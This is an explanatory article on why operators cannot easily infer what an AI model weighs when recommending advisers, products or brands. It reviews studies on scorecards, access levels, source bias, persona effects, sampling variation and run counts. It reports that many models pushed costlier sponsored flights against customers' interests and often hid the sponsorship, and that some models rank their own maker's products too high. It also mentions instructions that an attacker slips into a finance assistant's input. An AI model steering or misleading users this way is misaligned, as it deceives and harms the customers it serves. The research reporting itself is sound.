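# Why operators cannot reliably predict what an AI model weighs in its recommendations, and how far the factors can be inferred

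## What an AI recommendation is made from

Many businesses sell products that run on a large language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time. Most of these businesses did not train the model they use. In these products, the model often recommends things such as headphones, a supplier, a financial adviser or a job candidate. When someone asks the business why the model made a particular choice, there is no list of criteria to consult, so businesses, sellers and auditors try to infer from the outside what influenced it.

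In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) describe a set-up they built at the bank BNY, in which AI models match invented wealth-management clients with advisers. Each model receives a client profile of 18 fields, such as age, income, investible assets and financial goals, together with the records of 13 advisers, and names the best match. In instructions printed in the paper, the researchers told each model to consider how well an adviser's practice focus, target generation, usual range of assets and approach fit the client's needs. They did not say how much each of these should count, or how a client's marital status should affect the result.

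The provider is the company that trained the model and offers access to it. The firm is the operator. It builds a product on the provider's model and writes the standing instructions, usually without being able to see inside the model. *Claude's Constitution*, in which the provider Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, uses "operator" in the same sense and distinguishes operators from the end users they serve. A factor is any feature of the input that, if changed, would alter what the model recommends, or how often, whether or not the model mentions it. The client's age is a factor if a different age would send some clients to a different adviser. The weight of a factor is the size of its effect over a stated set of cases. This is different from a model's "weights" in the engineering sense, which are its parameters, the numbers that training sets.

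### A scorecard and a language model

A credit score is calculated from a short list of known factors. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how a score is usually built. The model builder picks a small number of characteristics, typically eight to fifteen, and uses data on past loans to assign points to every possible value of each. An applicant's score is the sum of the points for their values.

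SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, now also publishes the points. On 17 March 2026, it replaced a score based on about 250 data attributes with one based on twelve criteria (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). Under SCHUFA's rules, a person with no payment disruptions on file gets 264 points, plus 63 for ten years in the same home and 59 for a credit card five years old. These add up to 386, on a scale that runs up to 999. If the person moves house, the address points drop to zero and the score falls by 63, whatever the other eleven criteria contain. SCHUFA also discloses that it calculates no score for someone with an unpaid default.

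The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) collected complaints from people whose rating fell under the new score although their finances and payment habits had not changed. The published points show how much each criterion counts, but people can still dispute those weights.

A language model has no such table. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far, runs it through billions of parameters, and arrives at a score z for every token it could write next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

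p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose there are only two advisers to choose from, and the tokens that begin their names score 2 and 1. The program picks the first adviser about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 88 per cent of the time at 0.5.

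The client's age enters this calculation as a few tokens among thousands. No parameter stores the points for age, and the effect of the age tokens on the result depends on the rest of the text. The same is true of price in shopping recommendations. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, an OpenAI help page on how its chatbot picks products, explains that the chatbot focuses more on price when a shopper gives a budget of $30 and may focus on other things when nobody mentions price. The page gives no numbers, but a single number for price would mean little anyway. Because the effect of price changes with the request, a weight is meaningful only for a stated set of cases.

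At least one provider has also deliberately given up some of the predictability that an operator would want from a scorecard. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement in its models to giving them strict rules, and concedes that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

### What enters one recommendation

Seven ingredients go into the name the client sees. The table lists them in the order in which they enter.

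| Ingredient | Who sets it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider | Provider; outsiders get a general description at most |
| Later training on ratings | Provider | Provider; outsiders see a statement of aims, where one exists |
| Provider's instructions | Provider | Provider; everyone, if the provider publishes them |
| System prompt | Operator | Operator; normally not the user |
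| Retrieved pages or catalogue entries | Operator or provider picks the sources; sellers and publishers write the content | Whoever runs the retrieval and keeps the logs |
| User's words and history | User; the product decides what to store and pass on | Operator; the user sees part of it |
| Random sampling | Provider, or operator where the settings are open | Operator sees the settings and the result |

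A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and whatever that text contains about wealth managers, professional certificates or brands of headphones influences its parameters. This influence can directly affect a recommendation. OpenAI lists the answers ChatGPT generates before considering new search results among the factors that determine which products appear. Training text can therefore help or hurt a brand even when it isn't retrieved for the shopper's request.

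The provider then trains the model further on ratings, by people or other models, of which answers are better. Documents about desired behaviour are used at this stage. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how a user in late 2025 coaxed Claude Opus 4.5 into reciting a long description of its own values, which came from training and was not in the system prompt. The published version runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published for that model. So a large body of guidance can shape an answer without any of it appearing in an operator's logs, even if they record every word that goes in and out.

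A recommendation also depends on text that the model reads when it is used. Providers write some of these instructions, at least for their own apps. According to Lawfare, Anthropic publishes its instructions, other laboratories keep theirs private, and such instructions may change rapidly. The operator adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user writes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the rules the company writes for its models, explains that every instruction carries a level of authority and that developers, such as the operator, cannot override the hard rules at the highest level.

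Some retrieved material comes from people with a stake in the outcome. In the BNY set-up, the researchers included every adviser's record in each request. Each record listed the adviser's certifications, practice focus, geographic coverage and attitude to risk conversations, along with a short biography. A real firm would probably let advisers write their own biographies. In ChatGPT's shopping results, prices and product descriptions come from merchants and other third parties, so sellers supply some of the information the model uses to compare them.

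Besides the user's question, ChatGPT may draw on stored memories and on custom instructions, which are preferences the user has saved. In OpenAI's example, a shopper who once said she dislikes clowns later sees no clown costumes for her dog. OpenAI counts memory and custom instructions as features of the product, separate from the model. A seller who tests the model alone through the API, the interface other software uses to reach it, therefore tests something different from what a shopper with two years of history uses.

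Sampling is the last step. Pawar and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the program take the highest-scoring token each time. This reduces the variation between runs of the same request but does not always remove it.

### Three questions inside "why this adviser?"

A client who asks why she got a recommendation may want to know which factors changed it. Suppose she is 61 and owns a business. The firm can change her age to 35, keep everything else the same, and run the request again several times to see whether the model recommends a different adviser. The result depends on the replacement age, because changing it to 60 may have no effect even if changing it to 35 has a large one.

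A regulator or a passed-over adviser more often wants to know which factors matter on average. To find out, the firm would make the same change for many clients and count how often the recommendation changes. A factor can matter on average but not for a particular client, or the reverse. Changing this client's age might not affect her recommendation, because she owns a business and only one adviser specialises in business owners, even if the same change would redirect a third of the firm's other clients. Her preference for email over telephone might have decided her case if two advisers were otherwise equally suitable, though that preference rarely changes the recommendation for other clients.

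Someone who has to vouch for the assistant in untested situations needs to know what computation produced the answer, and experiments on inputs and outputs do not settle this. Two models could choose the same adviser for every client in a test, one by comparing the client's assets with the adviser's usual range and the other by using a learned association between certain occupations and certain biographies. They would then choose different advisers for the first client who did not fit the pattern. OpenAI describes this risk in its own training, where a model can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Pawar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to observable behaviour and state that their scores do not recover the model's internal computations.

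SCHUFA's score uses a single table of points that explains one person's result, shows how a change in any criterion would affect everyone else's, and gives the whole computation when the points are added up. People used to scorecards expect one answer to "why". With a language model, an operator who uses its average behaviour to explain a single case, or treats a single case as proof of how the model works, is answering a different question from the one asked.

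### Who can answer which question

How much a person can find out about a model depends on their access to it. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as black-box access plus the parameters and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Outside-the-box access covers code, data, documentation and internal test results.

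"Grey-box" has two easily confused meanings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the scores the model assigns to each possible next token. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for the position most operators are in, where a business holds the logs, prompts and retrieved documents around a model but has none of its internals.

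Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case similar to the adviser example, in which a financial advisory firm's assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be tampered training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, instructions that an attacker slipped into the input, or a model update. The firm can compare logs and replay the episode with the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The provider can check whether the behaviour goes back to training data. An outside regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause from behaviour, with less confidence. Although the case is hypothetical, what each party can investigate follows from what it has access to.

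A user can learn a little about what affected her own answer by rewording her request and trying again. But she cannot see the system prompt or be sure that stored memories stayed the same between tries, and she has no other clients to compare herself with.

The operator is much better placed to test which factors affect a recommendation, because it can hold its prompt and adviser records fixed, change one field at a time and repeat the test over thousands of profiles. This lets it study both a single case and the average for its own product. However, it cannot inspect the model's computation or control what the provider changes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list provider updates and hidden routing between models among the things that make behaviour hard to reproduce.

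An outside auditor who has the model's parameters can study its computation as far as current methods allow. To draw conclusions about the firm's clients, the auditor also needs the firm's prompt and records, since the same model may choose differently with another prompt. Few auditors have this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that third parties usually have only black-box access through an API, and that even this is at the developer's discretion.

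The provider has the best chance of tracing a preference to its source because it has the parameters, the training data and its own test results. But having these does not mean it knows which clients a given firm serves or what the firm's advisers wrote in their biographies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor has complete visibility into a complex AI system. The parameters are also hard to interpret, even for the provider, because they are billions of unlabeled numbers.

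These positions depend on what each party holds, which a party can change. An operator that downloads a model with published parameters and runs it on its own machines gains white-box access and can keep using the same version, though the training data will usually remain with the provider.

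## Why the operator's instructions do not settle the factors

A system prompt only shifts the scores of possible tokens, as the rest of the input does. The instruction "recommend the best adviser for this client" makes it very likely that the model will answer with an adviser's name. The operator may think it also sets the criterion, but it leaves open whether long experience with business owners should outweigh a closer match on assets, and by how much. The model still has to name someone, so one adviser's score must come out above the others. Where the prompt gives no reason for the difference, it comes from what the model learned in training.

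Naming the criteria leaves the model less to decide, but the model still has to weigh them against each other. For example, a model that followed the BNY instructions exactly still had to choose between an adviser who suited the client's generation and one who suited the client's level of assets.

### Twenty products and a one-line request

In November 2026, Search Engine Journal published a journalist's test of how models choose products when given almost no instruction. The journalist searched the catalogue of Shopify, a company whose software runs online shops, saved the top 20 results of each search, and gave the same lists to three Claude models. For each product, the models saw the title, shop, price, star rating, number of reviews, a one-line summary and three features. The journalist told each model that it was a shopping agent and should choose the one product it would buy for the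 person. The request was only the search words, such as "coffee beans" or "water bottle". Each model answered each of six requests 50 times, with no memory of its earlier answers.

The three models' favourite products matched in none of the six searches. Each time, two models agreed and the third had a different favourite.

| Model | Average share of picks going to its favourite | Share going to the catalogue's top result | Reasons calling the choice "safe" or "safest" |
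|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 8% | 1 of 300 |
| Sonnet 5 | 94% | 0% | 11 of 300 |
| Opus 5 | 89% | 20% | 222 of 300 |

All three models received the same instruction, so it cannot explain why they favoured different products. An operator who had tried only Sonnet would have seen the same product nearly every time and could easily have attributed this to the instruction.

Haiku and Sonnet tended to rely on review counts. Both favoured the product with the most reviews for backpacks, coffee beans and water bottles, and Haiku did so for yoga mats too. Opus never favoured the most-reviewed product. It chose the general-purpose version, such as the everyday backpack, and once explained that a medium roast was "the safest crowd-pleaser", although nobody had asked for a safe choice. The evidence for this preference is weaker than the evidence for review counts, because it comes largely from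 Opus's own explanations, whereas anyone can check from the list whether a pick had the most reviews.

The catalogue gave one water bottle 447,221 reviews, while the shop's own page showed 6,537, and the journalist could not find out what the larger number counted. Haiku picked that bottle 45 times out of 50 and Sonnet 39 times, while Opus always picked another bottle. An operator who switched from Opus to Haiku to save money would have made an unexplained review count decisive without changing the prompt.

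The journalist also ran each of eight skincare searches ten times per model with the list in the catalogue's order and ten times with it reversed, and counted how often each model picked the product that the catalogue ranked first. For mineral sunscreen, all three models almost stopped picking that product when it was listed last. Haiku and Opus did the same for lip balm. Over all eight searches, Haiku picked the top-ranked product 28 times out of 80 in the catalogue's order and 11 times in the reversed order. Sonnet went from 15 to 11, a drop small enough to be chance. The reasons the models gave never included position.

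One journalist ran this test on three models from one provider, and it was not peer reviewed. The journalist used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which may add its own text to a request. Each model made 50 picks per search, so the different favourites are unlikely to be due to chance. But the journalist deliberately kept the instruction bare, so the test doesn't show how often the models would disagree under a real operator's longer prompt.

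### Names the model already favours

Training gives models, among other things, preferences for particular names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers for such preferences. The researchers showed a model two items with the same meaning but different sources attached, and asked which was better. With news stories, for example, the model had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. Because the researchers controlled for the order of the items, a model that judged only the content would have picked each source about half the time.

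The larger models in the group often had strong preferences that depended on the subject. When the researchers attached the *New England Journal of Medicine* to papers on health, the models chose it 96 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. Best Buy won 97 per cent of comparisons involving electronics and 51 per cent of those involving groceries. An operator might be happy with both of these differences, but others are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time under its name, but only 53 per cent under its handle on the social network X. Models also often assigned different levels of prestige to the same age depending on whether it was given as a founding year ("established in") or as a number of years.

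Khan and colleagues then moved to real articles on 3,855 news events, taken from a site that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. They gave a model three articles on an event and had it choose one. The choices changed considerably when the researchers revealed the outlets' names, and again when they swapped the names between articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when the text under the outlet's name came from the other side.

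An operator who heard of this would probably add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to favour any source. When the researchers tried this, it did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. Models told to ignore the order of a list also still respond to it, as a later section describes.

These 12 models were old by late 2026, and most were small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The researchers also could not explain where the preferences came from. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, but the counts did not explain the rankings. They found that two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, had markedly different preferences after their later training diverged. An operator therefore cannot infer which sources a model prefers from how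 famous the sources are or from the preferences of a related model.

A model can favour its own provider's products. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank their makers' and competitors' products for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. They compared the rankings with the products' results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, and OpenAI's models did this most.

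That is roughly one place too high in one ranking out of five. The effect is small, and it depends on benchmarks being the right measure, since a product can deserve a higher place for reasons that benchmarks miss. It hardly matters for a shop that sells headphones, but for an operator whose assistant recommends software to businesses, it is a conflict of interest that came from the model, not the prompt.

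### When someone pays for the recommendation

Other conflicts of interest come from the operator. An operator that earns commission may ask the model to favour its sponsors. It has decided that sponsorship should count, but it usually has not decided how much it should count against the customer's interest, or whether it should count more for some customers than others.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such a request. A customer asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheaper one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the model to prioritise the sponsoring airlines. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial so that an airline's reputation could not explain the result, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

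Eighteen of 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. All the models received the same sponsorship instruction, so an operator could not have predicted from the instruction alone whether most customers would hear about the cheaper flight first.

The customer's apparent income also affected the recommendations. In this test, the researchers did not state an income but included details in the request, such as the customer's occupation, that suggested a privileged or a disadvantaged background. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of the customers who seemed well off and 48.6 per cent of those who seemed poor. Only three of the weaker models reversed the pattern. One could defend the difference because a rich customer can more easily afford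 an expensive ticket, but the operator never told the models to recommend the sponsored flight more often to richer customers.

Operators often turn reasoning on for accuracy or off for speed and cost, but turning it on also widened the gap between how the models treated rich and poor customers. When models reasoned in text before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 17.5 percentage points more often. For poorer customers the rate fell by 9 points, although that change was within the margin of error.

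In a follow-up, the researchers gave the models exact figures for the customer's funds and the commission. They then fitted a formula to the choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. α is the model's basic leaning towards the sponsored flight, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. In effect, many responded to whether a flight was sponsored rather than to how much commission it earned, so an operator who expected a 20 per cent commission to influence recommendations more than a 1 per cent one would often have been wrong. Even when the customer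 could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the more expensive one 21.4 per cent of the time on average.

Reading the assistant's answers would not necessarily have revealed this. In another experiment, customers asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and every model mentioned the sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When models mentioned it, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average.

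A model can also see commission that the system prompt doesn't mention. According to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (2026), Shopify has begun a limited preview in which it pays the developer of a shopping agent 0.3 per cent of an order for a promoted product, and more if the shop adds to it. Search results list the total commission beside the price, rating and review count. If the developer passes these results on unfiltered, the model sees the commission and might respond to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do, and the flight experiments are weak evidence at best, because their system prompt asked for sponsors to come first.

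### Who seems to be asking

A model can infer more about a user than income. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) varied the whole description of the buyer. They wrote ten personas, including the founder of a small American start-up, a purchasing executive at a large company and a finance manager in Germany. They introduced each persona in a sentence, then asked the same question about which product to buy. They put up to eight such questions to two set-ups of an OpenAI model and one of an Anthropic model, ten times each, for 2,000 runs in total.

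They measured how far two sets of recommended brands overlapped with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = (brands in both sets) / (brands in either set)

If two sets of five brands have three in common, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. With two in common, it is 2/8, or 0.25. When the persona stayed the same, the average overlap between repeated runs was between 0.42 and 0.51, depending on the model. When the persona changed, it fell to between 0.22 and 0.35. So for lists of about five brands, changing the persona reduces the overlap by roughly one brand, in addition to the considerable variation between repeated runs.

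The best-known brands in a category mostly stayed on the list whichever persona was asking. Mid-sized brands changed much more, by up to 75 per cent between personas. That figure may include changes that the persona did not cause, because Jack and colleagues did not subtract the variation that occurs with the same persona, although they did so for the overall result. The overall comparison is also slightly uneven, because the same-persona figure compares sets built from five runs each, while the cross-persona figure uses sets built from ten.

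All the authors work for Unusual, a company in the business of AI brand recommendations, and they conclude that brands should produce separate content for separate kinds of buyer. The company gains if persona effects look large. The direction of the result is still plausible, and for some personas it is obviously right. A German finance manager needs software that handles German tax, and a model that ignored this would be a worse adviser. But the operator gets unwanted adjustments along with the useful ones, because the prompt that lets the model account for German tax also lets it treat "small start-up" as a reason to leave out a supplier that would have suited the firm.

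### What detailed instructions fix

It helps to state what matters more explicitly than these prompts did, most of all when the criterion is a single quantity that the model can calculate. According to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models choose between coffees in a simulated shop, where each model had to request the price, package weight and other details separately. The models succeeded in 94 per cent of sessions on average when told plainly to find the lowest price per weight, and in 89 per cent when given a vaguer goal.

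The wording made a much bigger difference when the researchers charged a pretend $10 for every detail the model looked up. The share of sessions in which models chose the cheapest coffee fell to 29 per cent with the vague goal, but only to 83 per cent with the precise one. Under the vague goal, models often never asked for the weight, which they needed to work out a unit price. Besides defining the goal, the precise instruction evidently made models more likely to look up the information it required. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, however, and no real shop charges such a fee.

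A precise instruction settles less when several factors matter at once. Khan and colleagues had models choose among sellers offering the same product on Amazon. Without guidance, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4 per cent of the time, and an instruction to focus on price raised this to 70 per cent. An instruction to focus on delivery time raised its picks of the fastest seller from 53.9 to 69.3 per cent, but the model then gave less weight to price. An operator who writes "prioritise fast delivery" therefore also changes the weight of price, by an amount the instruction does not specify.

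A phrase that sounds like a criterion can also introduce a factor the operator did not intend. For Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, a journalist gave nine models from three providers a budget for Christmas presents. One of the ten listings on each shelf was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of its rivals'. The models bought the fake 19 per cent of the time when the request stated no preference and 53 per cent of the time when it asked for "the best value", even though the second request appears to give more information. The results also varied widely between models given the same set of requests. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku bought it 216 times.

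Wu and colleagues reworded their sponsorship prompt in two ways without changing its meaning, and found no statistically significant difference in how often the models recommended the sponsored flight. They then told the models to serve only the customer's interest, only the company's, or both equally. Many models moved in the requested direction, but not nearly all the way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often with nearly every version of this instruction than without it, and often did so in more than 90 per cent of trials even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended reasoning off, recommended it much less often whichever version it was given. An operator who added "act only in the customer's interest" to a GPT-5.1 product without testing it could have made the model recommend sponsored options more often.

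Operators use language models for judgements that are hard to reduce to a scorecard, such as whether an adviser's way of talking about risk suits a nervous client. In principle, an operator could leave nothing to the model by assigning points for a matching range of assets, experience with business owners and so on, and recommending the adviser with the highest total, but an ordinary program would add up the points more reliably. Someone would still have to decide how many points the adviser's way of talking about risk is worth for a particular client, and if the model decides, the factors behind its judgement are as unsettled as before.

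## Checking whether a recommendation repeats

An operator who wants to know why a model recommended a particular adviser should first send the same request many more times and count how often the model names her. If it names her in 95 runs out of 100, there is a stable preference to explain. If it names her in 20, and four colleagues about as often, the answer the client received was largely a matter of chance. The share of runs in which the model picks or names an option is called the selection rate. Tests of factors compare these rates, so an operator cannot run them with only one answer.

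### Why the same request gets different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling, because each randomly drawn token affects the ones after it. If a list of kitchen knives happens to open with a cheap brand, it may continue differently than if it had opened with an expensive one.

Identical requests to a model on shared servers often get different answers, even at a temperature of 0, which removes the random draw. In a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models.

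Rounding is part of the reason a recommendation may not repeat. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines analysis, which traces the problem mainly to how busy the server is, rather than to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers commonly blamed. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with demand and affects how the server carries out the calculation.

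These rounding differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens have almost the same score. A long answer contains many such near-ties, and one changed word can alter everything after it. If the answer is just an adviser's name, rounding can change it only when two advisers have almost the same score. Software can remove the effect but adds about 34 per cent overhead, according to Morph. An operator that uses a provider's API depends on the provider to install it.

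If the product searches the web, the model may also read different pages on different days. Users add variation by wording the same question differently. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of brands in AI search, therefore recommends treating a brand's visibility as a distribution across runs, prompts and time. An operator can partly separate these sources of variation by saving the retrieved pages and replaying them with a fixed question. Any variation that remains comes from sampling and the servers.

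### Nearly 3,000 lists of brands

In January 2026, SparkToro, which sells audience research, and Gumshoe, which sells tracking of brands in AI answers, published a test of how often popular assistants repeat their recommendations. Six hundred volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search and pasted the answers into a form. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, they collected 2,961 responses, running each prompt 60 to 100 times on each platform. In one prompt, which Momentic's *SparkToro* reproduces, they asked for the top chef's knives for an amateur cook with less than $300 to spend.

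Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that two answers to the same prompt had less than a 1 in 100 chance of listing the same brands. The chance of getting the same brands in the same order was closer to 1 in 1,000. The lists also varied in length, from two or three names to more than ten.

The share of answers that named a particular brand was much steadier. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded talk, co-founder Rand Fishkin gives the example of City of Hope, a cancer hospital. ChatGPT named it in 69 of 71 answers but put it first in only about a third of them.

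Lists can almost never repeat even when each brand appears in a constant share of answers. Suppose ten brands each have a 70 per cent chance of appearing in an answer, independently of one another. Two answers agree about a brand if both name it or both omit it, and the probability of this is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The probability that they agree about all ten is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. Position varies even more, because a brand moves up or down whenever a competitor above it drops out or changes places.

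Fishkin's evidence supports the claim that an operator can learn little from the rank in a single answer, but not his broader conclusion that order in these lists is random and companies should ignore it. If the hospital lists usually had more than three names, a hospital placed at random would come first in fewer than a third of them. With enough runs, an operator can also estimate how often a brand comes first.

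How consistent the recommendations were depended on the market. Los Angeles has 11 dealerships that sell Volvos, and the assistants named only nine of them across all their answers. Google's AI alone named more than 200 novels when asked for science fiction.

SparkToro and Gumshoe also asked people to write their own prompts for the same task, finding headphones for a relative who travels. The 142 prompts had little wording in common. SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* reports that they averaged 0.081 on a scale of similarity in meaning where 1 means identical. Yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55 to 77 per cent of the 994 answers. This consistency may hold only where a few famous brands dominate and the rewording adds no new criterion. In the Christmas shopping test described earlier, asking for "the best value" made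 the models much more likely to buy the fake product.

The study has not been peer reviewed, and its design mixes several kinds of variation. The researchers wanted to capture normal use, so the volunteers used their own accounts and settings. Some differences between answers may therefore come from stored memories or location rather than chance. The Google results combine AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, with AI Mode, a separate chat feature that the volunteers used when no summary appeared. Search Engine Journal reports data from the marketing-software company Ahrefs showing that these two features cite different sources for the same query 87 per cent of the time. An operator with one fixed prompt and no user history might well see less variation than the volunteers did.

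Both companies also have a stake in the result. Gumshoe sells the kind of visibility percentage that the study found useful. Fishkin says in his talk that SparkToro has no stake because it doesn't sell tracking, but he also presents a new SparkToro feature that suggests prompts for customers to enter in tracking tools. However, he had expected to find tracking pointless, and the researchers published their method and raw data for others to check.

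### Turning prose into counts

To calculate a selection rate, someone first has to decide what each answer recommended. This is easy in the BNY set-up, because the model returns one of 13 names. But a shopping assistant may praise two products, mention a third as a cheaper alternative and warn against a fourth. A program that searches for brand names would count all four as recommendations.

SparkToro's staff cleaned up the answers by hand. They treated "Victorinox Pro" and "Victorinox Fibrox Pro" as the same knife and counted several Wüsthof models in one answer as one mention of Wüsthof. These choices affect the result, because a brand can appear in nearly every answer even if none of its products appears in more than a few.

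Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work in ChoiceEval, a method for auditing models' preferences that they describe in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*. It uses 2,070 questions on ten topics, from laptops to wine regions, written for nine kinds of user, such as budget-conscious shoppers. The researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in a fresh chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

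They then had GPT-4o extract the top five recommendations from each answer, in order. It did this five times per answer, with some randomness, and the five names with the most votes became the final list. A person merged different names for the same thing, such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". A human reviewer checked the lists for 15 questions per topic and, after this clean-up, agreed with all of them. This check matters because voting would not correct a mistake GPT-4o made regularly, such as treating a warning as a recommendation.

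From the final lists, Rienecker and colleagues calculated an inclusion rate:

inclusion rate = (questions for which the brand is in the top five) / (all questions on the topic)

GPT-4o included Tesla in its answers to 92.2 per cent of the questions about electric cars. Portland, the city it recommended most often for a weekend away, appeared in only 28 per cent of the answers on that topic. Rienecker and colleagues collected these answers in March 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, but the method works with newer models.

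An inclusion rate over many questions differs from a selection rate for one request. A brand with an inclusion rate of 70 per cent might appear in every answer to 70 per cent of the questions, or in 70 per cent of the answers to each question. Whether the brand appears depends on the wording of the question in the first case and on chance in the second. An operator has to repeat individual questions to find out which case applies.

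The researchers repeated each topic five times, and the models' overall rankings of laptop brands barely changed. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.95 for all three models. This is compatible with SparkToro's finding because each ranking summarises 207 answers, which largely averages out the differences between them.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an operator sends a request 50 times and the model names a brand in 30 of the answers. The observed rate is 60 per cent, but another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

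interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the formula gives (0.638 ± 0.141)/1.077, or about 46 to 72 per cent. After 50 runs, the operator still cannot be sure that the model names the brand more than half the time.

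More runs reduce the margin of error, but slowly. For a brand that appears in half the answers, Switas' *Run an AI Visibility Panel That Can Tell a Real Change* puts it at 33 percentage points either way after five runs, 17 after 30 and 10 after 100.

Detecting a change takes far more runs than a rough estimate of one rate, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose a seller rewrites a product page and the true rate at which a model names the product rises from 60 to 65 per cent. The number of runs needed for each version of the page is approximately:

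n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 per cent power). With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, n is about 1,470 runs per version, so the seller needs nearly 3,000 runs in total. Detecting a rise to 70 per cent would take about 350 runs per version, and detecting a rise to 80 per cent would take about 80.

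A seller may ask an assistant once before the rewrite and once after it. If the rewrite raises the true rate from 60 to 65 per cent, the chance that the product is missing from the first answer and present in the second is 0.40 × 0.65, or 26 per cent. If the rewrite has no effect, the chance is 0.40 × 0.60, or 24 per cent. A useless rewrite would therefore appear to succeed almost as often as this useful one. With the useful rewrite, there is also a 21 per cent chance that the product appears in the first answer but not in the second.

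Fifty runs before and 50 after are still too few to detect a small effect. Even if the underlying rate stayed the same, the two observed rates would differ by ten percentage points or more roughly a third of the time.

The required number of runs also depends on how close the competitors are. A later paper by IQRush examined how many questions it takes for a ranking of the websites that AI search tools cite to settle. The blogger McKaye reports that most of the 30 tests took between 33 and 94 cited answers. According to Search Engine Journal, three tests had not settled after 125 questions, all of them on OpenAI's SearchGPT, where the leading sites were too close to tell apart.

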